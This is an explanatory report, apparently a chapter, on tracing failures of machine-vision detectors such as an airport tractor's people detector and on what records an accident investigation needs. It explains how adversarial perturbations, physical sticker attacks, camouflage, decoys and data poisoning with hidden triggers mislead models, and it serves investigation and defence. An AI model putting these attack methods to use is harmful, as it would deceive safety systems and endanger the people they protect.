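If an image has 10,000 values, the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. A score of 0.5, which meant "worker", becomes −0.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 2.5 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice.

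Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random steps of 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A detector can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still be easy to deceive.

The further the original score is from zero, the larger the step needed to reverse it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the step in each value that changes a score s to −s: 2|s| divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example that sum is 100, so a score of 0.5 needs steps of 0.01, while a score of 5 would need steps of 0.1, which are easier to see.

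Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build many of them from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated networks as linear for small changes and computed, in a single step, the change to each image that would most increase the network's error. They changed the pixels of handwritten digits by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits legible to people. One network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on random noise of that size hardly helped, but training it on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

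The linear explanation holds only partly for neural networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute what a network does at every point on a line between two inputs. Around test images, they found that a core assumption of the linear explanation was false in several networks. Networks given one kind of defensive training were also closer to linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had expected less linear models to resist attacks better. An attacker can still succeed when a network is not linear by taking a small step, recomputing the most damaging direction and stepping again.

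One of the competing explanations in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) is that models learn features that predict the answer well but break under small changes. The weakness would then be similar to the yellow-vest shortcut. This would also help explain why Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), that a barely perceptible change that misled one network could also mislead another trained on different images. Retraining the tractor's detector on clean data may therefore leave the weakness in place.

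### Objects, decoys and signals

On the apron, an attacker can only change something the camera sees, not set each pixel of its image. The change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

An attacker can deceive a deployed model by altering an object it observes. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and stickers that changed how a model read a road sign. Attacks on signs either hide a real sign or make the system report one that isn't there. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a variant in which the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the objects.

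Camouflage and decoys are much older than machine learning. Camouflage makes a real target look like something else, and a decoy makes something harmless look like a target. Neither requires knowledge of the model's weights, because an opponent can guess which features the model relies on, such as the outline of a wing, and cover or imitate them.

An attacker who sends false signals targets the sensor. A false radar echo can make an object appear where there is none, and the model may interpret that echo just as its training data would suggest. In that case, the model might need no repair, and the engineers should look at how the sensor checks what it receives. Jamming only drowns out the signal, so it is deception only if it causes the model to give a wrong answer. If a jammed tractor reports that its sensor has failed and stops, the attacker has disrupted the work but has not deceived the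 model.

### Decoys that fool people and stickers without intent

On 26 January 2026, a Russian drone struck a full-scale mock-up of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield, according to the news site SOFX. A good enough copy would fool a person looking at the same picture. If a model chose such a target, all three conditions would hold, so the case would count as deception. The useful fix would be to add another source of information, such as heat or movement, because more training on similar pictures probably would not help.

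A failure is not adversarial deception of a model if a person chose the target. Russia has fitted mock missiles to some Shahed attack drones. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes them as a way to make defenders waste resources on drones that look more important than they are. Because the mock missiles are meant to mislead people rather than a model, an evaluator would look for the cause in the defenders' procedures.

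If a mechanic puts an advertising sticker on a cart and the detector starts to miss workers beside it, the sticker is an unusual natural input rather than deception, because nobody intended the effect. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) uses a broader term, "AI corruption", which covers both deliberate and unintentional causes. This is convenient when nobody yet knows who put the sticker there. But intent affects what happens next, because a mechanic who learns of the problem will stop using the stickers, while an intruder may make a more effective one.

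Intent to mislead people does not make a failure adversarial deception either. British carmakers often paint test cars in zebra-like patterns so that competitors cannot study the new design, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. If a self-driving car failed to recognise one of these test cars, the pattern would have misled it, but the carmaker meant to mislead people.

In each of these cases, the sticker or paint is a contributing factor, like rain. The fault is whatever lets it cause a failure, such as a detector that responds too strongly to a pattern or a vehicle that depends on a single camera. Taking down one sticker protects the workers near that cart, but correcting the fault also protects them from later stickers.

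### From the laboratory to the road

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning: by 2004, researchers had shown how to evade the linear models in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's team showed that digital images could be altered to fool deep networks. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known physical demonstration, in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target model misread the sign as the class they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

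*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) quickly disputed the result. Eykholt's team had attacked a classifier, which only names what a picture shows. A detector also has to locate the sign, and it examines many overlapping regions, so the attack has to work in all of them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

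These experiments tested research models or a single car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how well such attacks work on commercial cars. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, without access to the software. They reproduced three published attacks, designed each using two publicly available detectors, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They ran each combination three times.

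The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred their attacks to other models. The originally reported success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would succeed. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

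Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If a single correct frame were enough to store the sign, an attack with an independent 84.8% chance of working on each frame would hide the sign through ten frames in a row only about 19% of the time. Memory helps attacks that create a false sign, because one success is enough.

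However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and a car with it failed twice. The cars probably also differ in their detectors, which nobody outside the companies could inspect. Memory also wouldn't help the tractor much, because workers move around, unlike stop signs.

Wang and colleagues also tested only at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four.

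The 6.67% is an average over attacks that nobody had adapted to these cars. An attacker who wanted to hide a stop sign from one particular model could buy or rent that car, try all six designs, and use the one that works.

### Evidence from fraud and war

The prominent real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss come from fraud and computer security. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a service that checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification. People wore masks, played videos of someone else or used deepfakes (artificially generated images or videos of a person). In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

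The taxonomy also cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and none seemed to have computed which change would most mislead the detector.

Military deception is similarly crude. In 2023, observers noticed tyres on the wings of Russian aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark supports the idea that such simple methods can deceive a model, but she gave no figures for any particular weapon.

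Around the end of May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian trucks painted with black and white stripes. Ukraine was using drones with machine vision to attack supply roads far behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, says the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images a model was trained on. By this account, the stripes are a deliberate distribution shift, and designing them requires no calculations using the model's weights. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until the drones' makers retrain the model.

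The paint may also backfire. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that striped trucks are more conspicuous to people, that infrared cameras may be unaffected, and that a drone could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. If so, the paint can help only when the model searches for targets and the operator never sees the ones it misses.

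To tell whether the stripes work, one would need to know how often drones passed striped and plain trucks on the same roads and how often they reported each. Nobody has published these figures. Counting destroyed trucks is not enough, because Russian units may paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads. Vesti.bg mentions 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May that a monitoring group had located, but such a count cannot include trucks that drones overlooked.

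Evidence is also lacking on whether decoys fool automated classifiers. Russian troops have put uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to distract drones with machine vision, but UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says there are no reliable data on whether this works. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk describes a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. He now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a reason to promote them, but he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

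There is even less field evidence that false sensor signals have deceived deployed models. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* relays a Ukrainian commander's account of decoy drones that look like missiles on radar. The account is second-hand, comes from one side in the war, and does not establish that a trained model, rather than a radar crew, mistook the decoys for missiles.

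### Overstated or under-detected?

The main argument that the threat is overstated is that sophisticated attacks seem rare outside research. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on real cars failed, and the phishing attackers needed only cropping and blurring. Attackers also have easier options. The National Academies write that ordinary threats, such as software vulnerabilities and insiders, "frequently dominate" the new ones. Someone who wants to disable the tractor's detector could cover the lens or steal a maintenance password.

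A successful deception tends to leave no trace. If a sticker causes a detector to miss a worker, the resulting record is the same as if the apron were empty. ID.me's count of 80,000 attempts includes only those it noticed. The phishing study covered only pages the detector had classified as uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently pass a page as harmless. Software that detects adversarial inputs does not dependably solve this problem. Researchers have defeated ten such methods, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting these inputs is as hard as resisting them.

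Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attacks. Crude deception is common wherever somebody gains from it, as in fraud and war, even if its success rate is unknown. Attacks that use finely computed patterns have rarely been recorded outside research. Because attacks can go undetected, the scarcity of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, but the possibility of missed attacks is not evidence that they exist. At a fenced airport where nobody profits from an injured worker, an evaluator should start with the ordinary causes of failure. For a weapon, the evaluator should consider deception among the first possible causes, because the enemy has every reason to deceive the model.

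The expected frequency of attacks also affects whether the repair is worthwhile. Training on adversarial examples makes a model harder to deceive but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose it raises the tractor's ordinary miss rate from 2% to 3%, and a hostile sticker is present in one encounter in 10,000. Over 100,000 encounters, the detector would miss about 1,000 more workers in exchange for being safer in the ten encounters with a sticker. The training would reduce total misses only if stickers appeared in more than about 1% of encounters.

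### Signs in operation

Deception usually produces errors that are confined to one object, place or opponent, on inputs the model normally handles.

| Deception | Where the errors appear |
|---|---|
| Altered object | Wherever that object is in view, on any vehicle with the same model |
| Sticker on the lens | In many different scenes, but from one camera |
| Camouflage | On one opponent's vehicles, starting when the paint changes; perhaps absent on infrared |
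| Decoy | False reports at places the opponent controls |
| False sensor signal | On one sensor, which disagrees with the others |

Suppose the tractor's detector misses 2% of workers overall, but 11 of 12 who stand next to one cart, in daylight and ordinary clothing. Chance cannot explain this difference. If somebody removes a sticker from the cart and the detector then finds the next 12 workers who stand there, the sticker was almost certainly involved. This test can't establish who put the sticker there or why, and a backdoor trigger would produce the same result.

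An opponent's reaction to a repair can be stronger evidence of deliberate deception. Humphreys expects Russian units to change their paint once the drones' models have learned the stripes, and pictures already show a truck with a swirling pattern instead. If the tractor's maker retrains the detector to handle the first sticker, and a different sticker with the same effect soon appears on another cart, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

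## What must be on record before a failure can be traced

An evaluator cannot check whether annotators labelled ponchos as cargo if the maker has deleted the labels, or test a sticker that a cleaner has thrown away. Much of the evidence dates from months or years before the accident, when nobody knew which parts would matter, so the maker and the airport have to decide in advance what to keep.

### From the accident back to the label

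Provenance is the record of where something came from and what has changed it since. Suppose a tractor hits a worker. The evaluator starts with the last image before the impact and has to find the version of the detector that processed it, the training run that produced that version, the data used in the run, the labels on those data, and the instructions the annotators followed. If each of these five links has an independent 90% chance of being intact, there is a 59% chance that all five are.

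The maker needs to keep a snapshot of the data, a fixed copy from the day of training, because datasets keep changing. After the accident, a conscientious engineer might correct 3,000 labels in the maker's database. If the database overwrites the old labels, nobody can show what the detector learned from, and engineers who retrain it "on the original data" will be using the corrected labels. A checksum stored with the training run would reveal that the data had changed but could not restore the old labels. The maker must sometimes delete data, for example when a worker uses a legal right to have his picture removed, but it can still record which images it deleted and when.

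Each cause also needs records of its own.

| Cause | Records | What nobody can decide without them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Data snapshot; labels; who or what produced each label, and under which instructions | Whether the detector learned from wrong labels, and whether the error began with an annotator or a program |
| Validation error | Test set; the rule that split it from the training data; acceptance criteria; all test results | Whether the test could have caught the fault |
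| Overfitting | Training program and settings; released parameters; copies from earlier in training; results of repeat runs | Whether a model that fitted the same data less closely would have found the worker |
| Overreliance | What the screen displayed; alerts; the operator's actions and other tasks | Whether she had a reason and enough time to intervene |
| Adversarial deception | Raw sensor input; the suspicious object; photographs of the scene | Whether the object caused the miss, and whether somebody arranged it |

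The acceptance criteria are the test results that the maker decided in advance to require for release. Suppose the maker had set a limit of 1% of workers missed, and the detector missed 2% but was released anyway. Then the test worked and somebody ignored the result, so the escape point is the decision to release the detector. Without dated criteria, the evaluator can't tell this case from one where the limit was too generous.

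To trace overfitting, the maker should keep the released parameters as well as the training recipe. Rerunning the training program with the same random numbers may still produce a slightly different model, because chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order.

The log of the operator's actions is useful only if its clock agrees with the camera's. The operator has little more than a second to press the stop button, so if the two clocks differ by a second, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether she reacted at once or only after the impact.

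The maker should save each image both as it left the camera and as it reached the model, since a difference between the two would expose faulty cropping. Compressing the saved images is risky because it discards fine detail, which may make up most of an adversarial pattern. If the pattern is lost, the detector could find the worker when the evaluator reruns it on the saved image, even though it missed the worker in the original.

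Storing every image is expensive. At ten images a second and one megabyte per image, a tractor produces 288 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, and 50 tractors produce over 14 terabytes. The maker will probably hold only the last 30 seconds and save them permanently after hard braking, an impact or a press of the stop button. But a tractor that fails to detect a worker doesn't brake for him, so if it passes close by and the operator doesn't notice either, the images are lost. Saving a few randomly chosen minutes from every shift would preserve some of these near misses and let the maker estimate the field error.

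### What companies record in practice

The evidence on actual record-keeping comes mostly from businesses where mistakes cause financial losses rather than deaths. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people, mostly data scientists or engineers, from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In sessions of about an hour, participants laid out their system on a poster, then described how real incidents had been discovered and how they had found the causes. The researchers transcribed the sessions and catalogued the information the teams used.

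The teams traced faults backwards from an odd output, looking for a change in code, configuration or data format at about the same time. Such changes were usually recorded, but in different systems from the ones that raised the alarm, and no software connected the two. One participant said their company tracked every version but did not automatically compare configuration changes with the sudden shifts that followed them. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a configuration change in the intake of source data. Another took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

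Only two of the seven groups had an automatically generated map of how data flowed between steps. One of them used it to quickly find the filter that had shrunk a sample.

The catalogue includes summary statistics of model inputs, which five groups recorded, but not the raw inputs, where the labels came from or how engineers split the test data. In the tractor case, a summary such as average brightness would not reveal a sticker. The groups may have kept the missing items elsewhere, because the researchers were studying monitoring rather than development. The researchers also did not check what people told them against dashboards or incident tickets. Companies in aviation or medicine may keep better records, but the study cannot establish that.

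Even complete technical records may not be enough to trace a failure. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping site where visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, a competitor's sale may have drawn the younger users away, or a fault may have corrupted the data. The drop could look the same in all three cases, but the engineers should wait in the first, retrain the model in the second and repair the data pipeline in the third. Similarly, if the tractors suddenly detect fewer workers, the cause may be a strike, new jackets or dirty lenses. To find out which, the evaluator would need the staff roster, the clothing orders and the cleaning log.

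A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the difficulty is widespread. Two researchers independently screened 6,860 items from academic databases, a preprint server and Google. They kept 60 about monitoring in real use, and the review added 34 more by following citations. Of these 94 sources, 37 were academic publications and the rest were preprints, tool websites and other material. Isolating the root cause was the most commonly reported challenge, appearing in 31 sources, and the review found few methods that directly help with it.

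Gaps in organisation and skills came second in the ranking with 30 sources, so the order could easily have been reversed. The count measures how many sources mention a problem, not how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Some of the mentions came from tool websites, whose owners have an interest in describing diagnosis as difficult. The review probably includes the focus-group study, so the two are not fully independent.

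Naveed and colleagues blame the difficulty partly on fragmented monitoring. They divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the control of AI agents, the computers that run the system, and the application. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. This gap matters less for a people detector, which has no agents and so only four layers. Their proposed remedy would still suit the tractor. Every image would carry an identifier that also appears in the detector's report, the braking command and the operator's display, so an evaluator could follow the image through the whole system. They also recommend introducing faults on purpose. The maker could corrupt some labels in a test copy of the data, retrain the detector, and see whether an investigator who didn't know about the change could find it from the records.

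### Models that another company trained

Many makers start with a large model that another company has pretrained on, say, a billion web images, then fine-tune it on their own much smaller set. The tractor's maker may have perfect records of its 50,000 apron images but none of the data that first taught the detector to recognise people.

Without the supplier's pretraining data, the evaluator cannot read the original labels or captions. If the maker's test images came from a public collection, they may also have been in the pretraining data, and nobody outside the supplier can rule this out. Repeat runs would show only how much the fine-tuning varies, because few makers could afford to repeat the pretraining even if they had the data. Engineers also can't remove the suspicious images and retrain the model, which makes it harder to tell a backdoor from an accidental weakness that a sticker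 exploits.

They can still narrow the search by swapping the pretrained model. Suppose they fine-tune ten detectors from the original model and ten from a competitor's, using the same apron images. If nine of the first ten miss the worker and only one of the second ten does, something about the original model contributed to the miss. They still would not know whether the fault lay in that model's data, design or training.

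Access to the data would help, but searching it would be slow. If the 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues were mixed with 250 million others, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including any of them, so the evaluator would need some idea of what to look for.

A failure is harder to trace when the maker never receives the pretrained model and only sends inputs to the supplier's service. If the supplier updates or withdraws the model, nobody outside that company can reproduce the failure on the version that caused it. A contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to keep old ones would prevent this, but the maker has to negotiate it before the accident.

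### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Their providers must also keep technical documentation that describes the training data and the labelling, though a description does not preserve the data themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names credit scoring and biometrics as examples of the first group, and lists logging and technical documentation among the postponed duties.

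The baggage tractor probably counts as machinery, which the regulation moves out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, including ones on logs and serious incidents, that apply by 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems for purely military use, so an evaluator of Navy weapons cannot rely on it.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

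Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. A team that needs two weeks to trace a fault might therefore have to report before it knows the cause. Under the Act's original 2024 text, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters because a worried maker may want to retrain the detector at once.

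The start date of the reporting duty is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, still lists 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 73, so the duty formally applies already. But the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, so it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on before December 2027.

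The Act requires suppliers of pretrained models to publish a summary of the training content. The summary may show that a supplier used a certain photo collection, but not which of its labels were wrong. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to give access to their systems, explain them and retain data, but the tractor's maker has no such power over its supplier.

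Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so it would not normally cover a tractor accident on a closed apron. A 2025 amendment set a five-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. The agency has amended the order three times, so an evaluator should check which version applied on the day of the crash.

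American makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death or serious injury to which their product may have contributed. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. These rules cover only products that legally count as medical devices, and they depend on somebody suspecting the device. When a prediction model fails to warn of sepsis, the staff see a patient die of sepsis and may never think to report the software.

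## How to tell the causes apart

With good records, an evaluator can run an accident again. The detector processes the same images as on the night when the tractor hit the worker, and engineers change one thing at a time, such as the cropping of the images or the labels in the training data, to see whether the detector then finds him. The work has eight steps:

1. Replay the recorded images through the version of the detector that was on the tractor.
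2. Check the inputs and the software around the model.
3. Find the component that went wrong.
4. Compare four error rates: in training, in the maker's report, on fresh data and in the field.
5. Inspect the training examples that most influenced the wrong answer.
6. Test for deception by removing any suspicious object.
7. Retrain without the suspect data, or with corrected labels, from several random starts.
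8. Find out whether an attentive operator would have had time to act.

The quick tests come first, because replaying half a minute of images takes minutes, while retraining can occupy a computer for weeks. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule at Amazon, where a software agent traces faults in language-model training. At each stage, the agent picks the test that needs the fewest resources and could prove its current hypothesis wrong. The eighth step doesn't depend on results from the others, so the evaluator can start it on the first day, while the operator still remembers the ride.

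If only one cause is at work, the tests should come out roughly as follows. A dash means the test has no bearing on that cause.

| Cause | Replay | Error rates | Similar training images | Suspicious object removed | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty input or onboard software | Detector finds the worker once engineers correct the fault | Good in the laboratory, bad on the tractor | Correct labels | – | – |
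| Corrupted training data | Same miss | Reported rate too good if the test labels share the error | Wrong or missing labels | Same miss | Correct labels remove the miss |
| Poisoning with a trigger | Same miss | Normal except near the trigger | Trigger in view, wrong labels | Detector finds the worker | Miss disappears without the poisoned images |
| Overfitting | Same miss | Clearly worse on fresh data than in training | Correct labels | Varies | Models that fit the data less closely find the worker more often |
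| Distribution shift | Same miss | Worse in the field than on fresh data | Few or none | Same miss | Miss remains until engineers add images from the new conditions |
| Deception | Same miss, if the recording kept the pattern | Normal except near the object | Correct labels | Detector finds the worker | Miss often remains |
| Validation error | – | Reported rate better than on fresh data | Near-copies in the test set, or the same wrong labels there | – | – |

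Overreliance has no row because it does not affect the detector's answer. Only the eighth step can reveal it.

### Replay and software faults

Engineers can run the last 30 seconds of images through the same version of the detector on a laboratory computer. If it misses the worker again, the images and the parameters are enough to explain the miss, and the evaluator can stop looking for an overloaded computer. If it finds him, something on the tractor was different. The onboard computer may have cropped the images, dropped some of them when it was overloaded, or held a damaged copy of the parameters. Running the recording on the tractor's own computer helps to narrow down the cause.

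A replay cannot show directly whether the tractor would have stopped, because braking would have changed the images the camera took from then on. Engineers have to calculate or simulate the outcome. For example, if the detector reports the worker at eight metres and the tractor needs three metres to stop, there is enough room.

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, lists what can go wrong in each of eleven steps of building and using a model. Its examples from self-driving vehicles include sensors with unsynchronized clocks, lost messages, and data that arrives in a new format after a sensor's firmware changes. The list is meant to prevent faults, so it suggests where to look but not how to tell which fault occurred.

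The training program can also be faulty, which is easy to mistake for bad data or overfitting. Wen and colleagues checked five language models on three training programs and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the average loss kept falling. In one case, a program swapped the rows and columns of some of a model's parameter matrices as it loaded them. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the mistake. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

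Amazon's team traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible. The team was evaluating its own tool, and on language models rather than detectors, but the result is still relevant to the tractor. If the training program is at fault, every detector retrained with it will have the same fault, whatever the engineers do to the labels. At least one retraining should therefore use a different version of the program.

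### Which component failed?

A self-driving vehicle often combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Several programs process the data from both, merge it and track the resulting objects. When the final list of objects omits a pedestrian, many of these programs may have given wrong outputs, some only because they received wrong inputs.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at a security conference in 2025, separate the two by experiment. Their software works as follows:

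1. Record the output of every component and mark those that miss an object, report one that is not there, or get its type, position or size wrong.
2. Where two branches merge, replace the output of the shorter branch with the correct one and run the system again. If the merged output becomes correct, keep that branch and drop the other. If it stays wrong, drop the corrected branch and suspect the merging program too.
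3. Within the remaining chain, correct the first half of the components. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault. Continue dividing until each component is either cleared or confirmed.

This applies the but-for test to components, which requires knowing what the correct output was. A simulator provides that output, but after a real accident engineers have to reconstruct it from recordings.

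The team tested the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, using seven groups of real faults that users had reported. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged components that were at fault with the share of faulty components that were flagged. The method averaged 95.4%, compared with 75.0% for the best of three other methods, and a diagnosis took about three interventions and under five minutes. It scored 96.7% on failures with one planted fault and 88.6% on failures with two.

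Some failures had several correct explanations, and the researchers calculated the 95.4% by comparing each answer with the explanation it matched best. In one case, Autoware missed a cyclist beside a car because one lidar program did not recognise him and another merged him with the car. Correcting either program might have been enough. When the score counted the components in all the correct explanations, the result for the system with camera and lidar fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. The method is therefore good at finding one repair that would have prevented the failure, but less good at finding everything that was broken. All seven groups involved missed objects, so the real faults provide no evidence about how well the method explains false reports.

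The same approach can also rule out a component as the cause. In another simulation, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the fault lay in the planning program, not in object recognition. The planning program was reading the raw lidar points as well as the filtered list of objects, so retraining a detector would not have fixed the problem.

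If nobody knows the correct output, engineers can check whether each component is at least consistent. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, add fog, blur or noise to an image, run the whole system on both versions, and record every component's output. Each component has rules about what should stay the same. For a component i, the blame score starts from

FCᵢ = (failed runs in which component i broke a rule) ÷ (all failed runs)

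and the scores are then scaled so that they add up to 1 across the system. On a rail-inspection system with an object detector and several classifiers, the detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of disturbance listed. But the scores for noise of one kind add up to only 0.25, so it is hard to interpret them as shares of the blame.

Consistency is also a poor measure of correctness, because a detector that misses the worker in both the clear image and the foggy one is perfectly consistent. In a separate check with three image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points but picked the wrong one as the worst, because the real difference in accuracy was only 0.16 points. The published rules for the detector have a more serious gap for the tractor. They require every object found in the foggy image to have been present in the clear one, but not the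 reverse, so a detector that stops detecting a worker in fog breaks no rule unless an evaluator adds one.

Both methods identify only the component that failed. If that component is the people detector, the evaluator still has to find out why it was wrong.

### Grouping the failures

When the system misses a single worker, many details might matter, including his clothes, his posture, the light and the cart beside him. If the airport has recordings of 200 misses, engineers can use software to look for details that many of them share.

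*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to group the images that a neural network gets wrong. The older method, HUDD, calculates how much each artificial neuron in the network contributed to each wrong answer, and groups images with similar patterns. The newer method, SAFE, does not need access to the network. It uses another network, trained on everyday photographs, to convert each image into a list of several hundred numbers, then compresses the lists and finds dense clusters among them. In both methods, an engineer looks at a few images from each group and decides what they have in common.

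A year later, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 variants of these methods on six tasks, such as recognising a drowsy driver or a child left in a car. They planted known problems, such as blur, darkness and unfamiliar objects. In the SAFE variant they recommended, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared the same planted problem, and 96.7% of the problems had at least one cluster consisting almost entirely of images with that problem. HUDD did worse on problems like blur, which affect the whole picture, because it groups images by the parts that drove the answer.

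Rare problems were harder to find. The recommended variant covered every problem that accounted for at least 18% of the failures, but only 85% of the less common ones, and none of the variants did well on problems below 5%. Among 200 missed workers, 5% is ten images, so a danger that has injured one person may not form a cluster. The engineers should therefore also search for images that resemble the accident.

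Attaoui and colleagues call the shared feature a root cause, but it is usually only a contributing factor, in the same sense as rain on the apron. A cluster of workers in ponchos is equally consistent with wrong labels, a lack of ponchos in the training data and a reliance on yellow vests. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause either. Retraining on images chosen with SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35% in the 2022 experiments, but new, correctly labelled images of ponchos would help in all three cases.

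### Dividing up a rise in errors

Step 4 compares error rates to split the field error into training error, overfitting and shift. It also compares the reported error rate with the rate on fresh data from the same source, which shows how inaccurate the maker's test was.

The evaluator can divide the part that comes from shift further. Dangerous conditions may have become more common, or the detector may do worse within each condition. If condition k makes up a share wₖ of the encounters and the detector misses a share eₖ of workers in it, the overall miss rate is

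w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

In the maker's test, 5% of the workers appeared on rainy nights. The detector missed 15% of those workers and 1.3% of the rest, or 2.0% overall. Suppose that at the airport 30% of encounters happen on rainy nights, and the detector misses 20% of workers then and 4% at other times. The overall miss rate is then 8.8%, a rise of 6.8 points.

The overall miss rate would be 5.4% with the airport's weather and the miss rates from the test, as calculated earlier. The extra rainy nights therefore account for 3.4 points, and worse performance within each condition accounts for the remaining 3.4. But this split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the miss rates first gives 4.8%, which assigns 2.8 points to worse performance and 4.0 to the weather. The results differ because extra rainy nights add more misses when the detector also does worse on them. An honest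 report would give both results, or their average.

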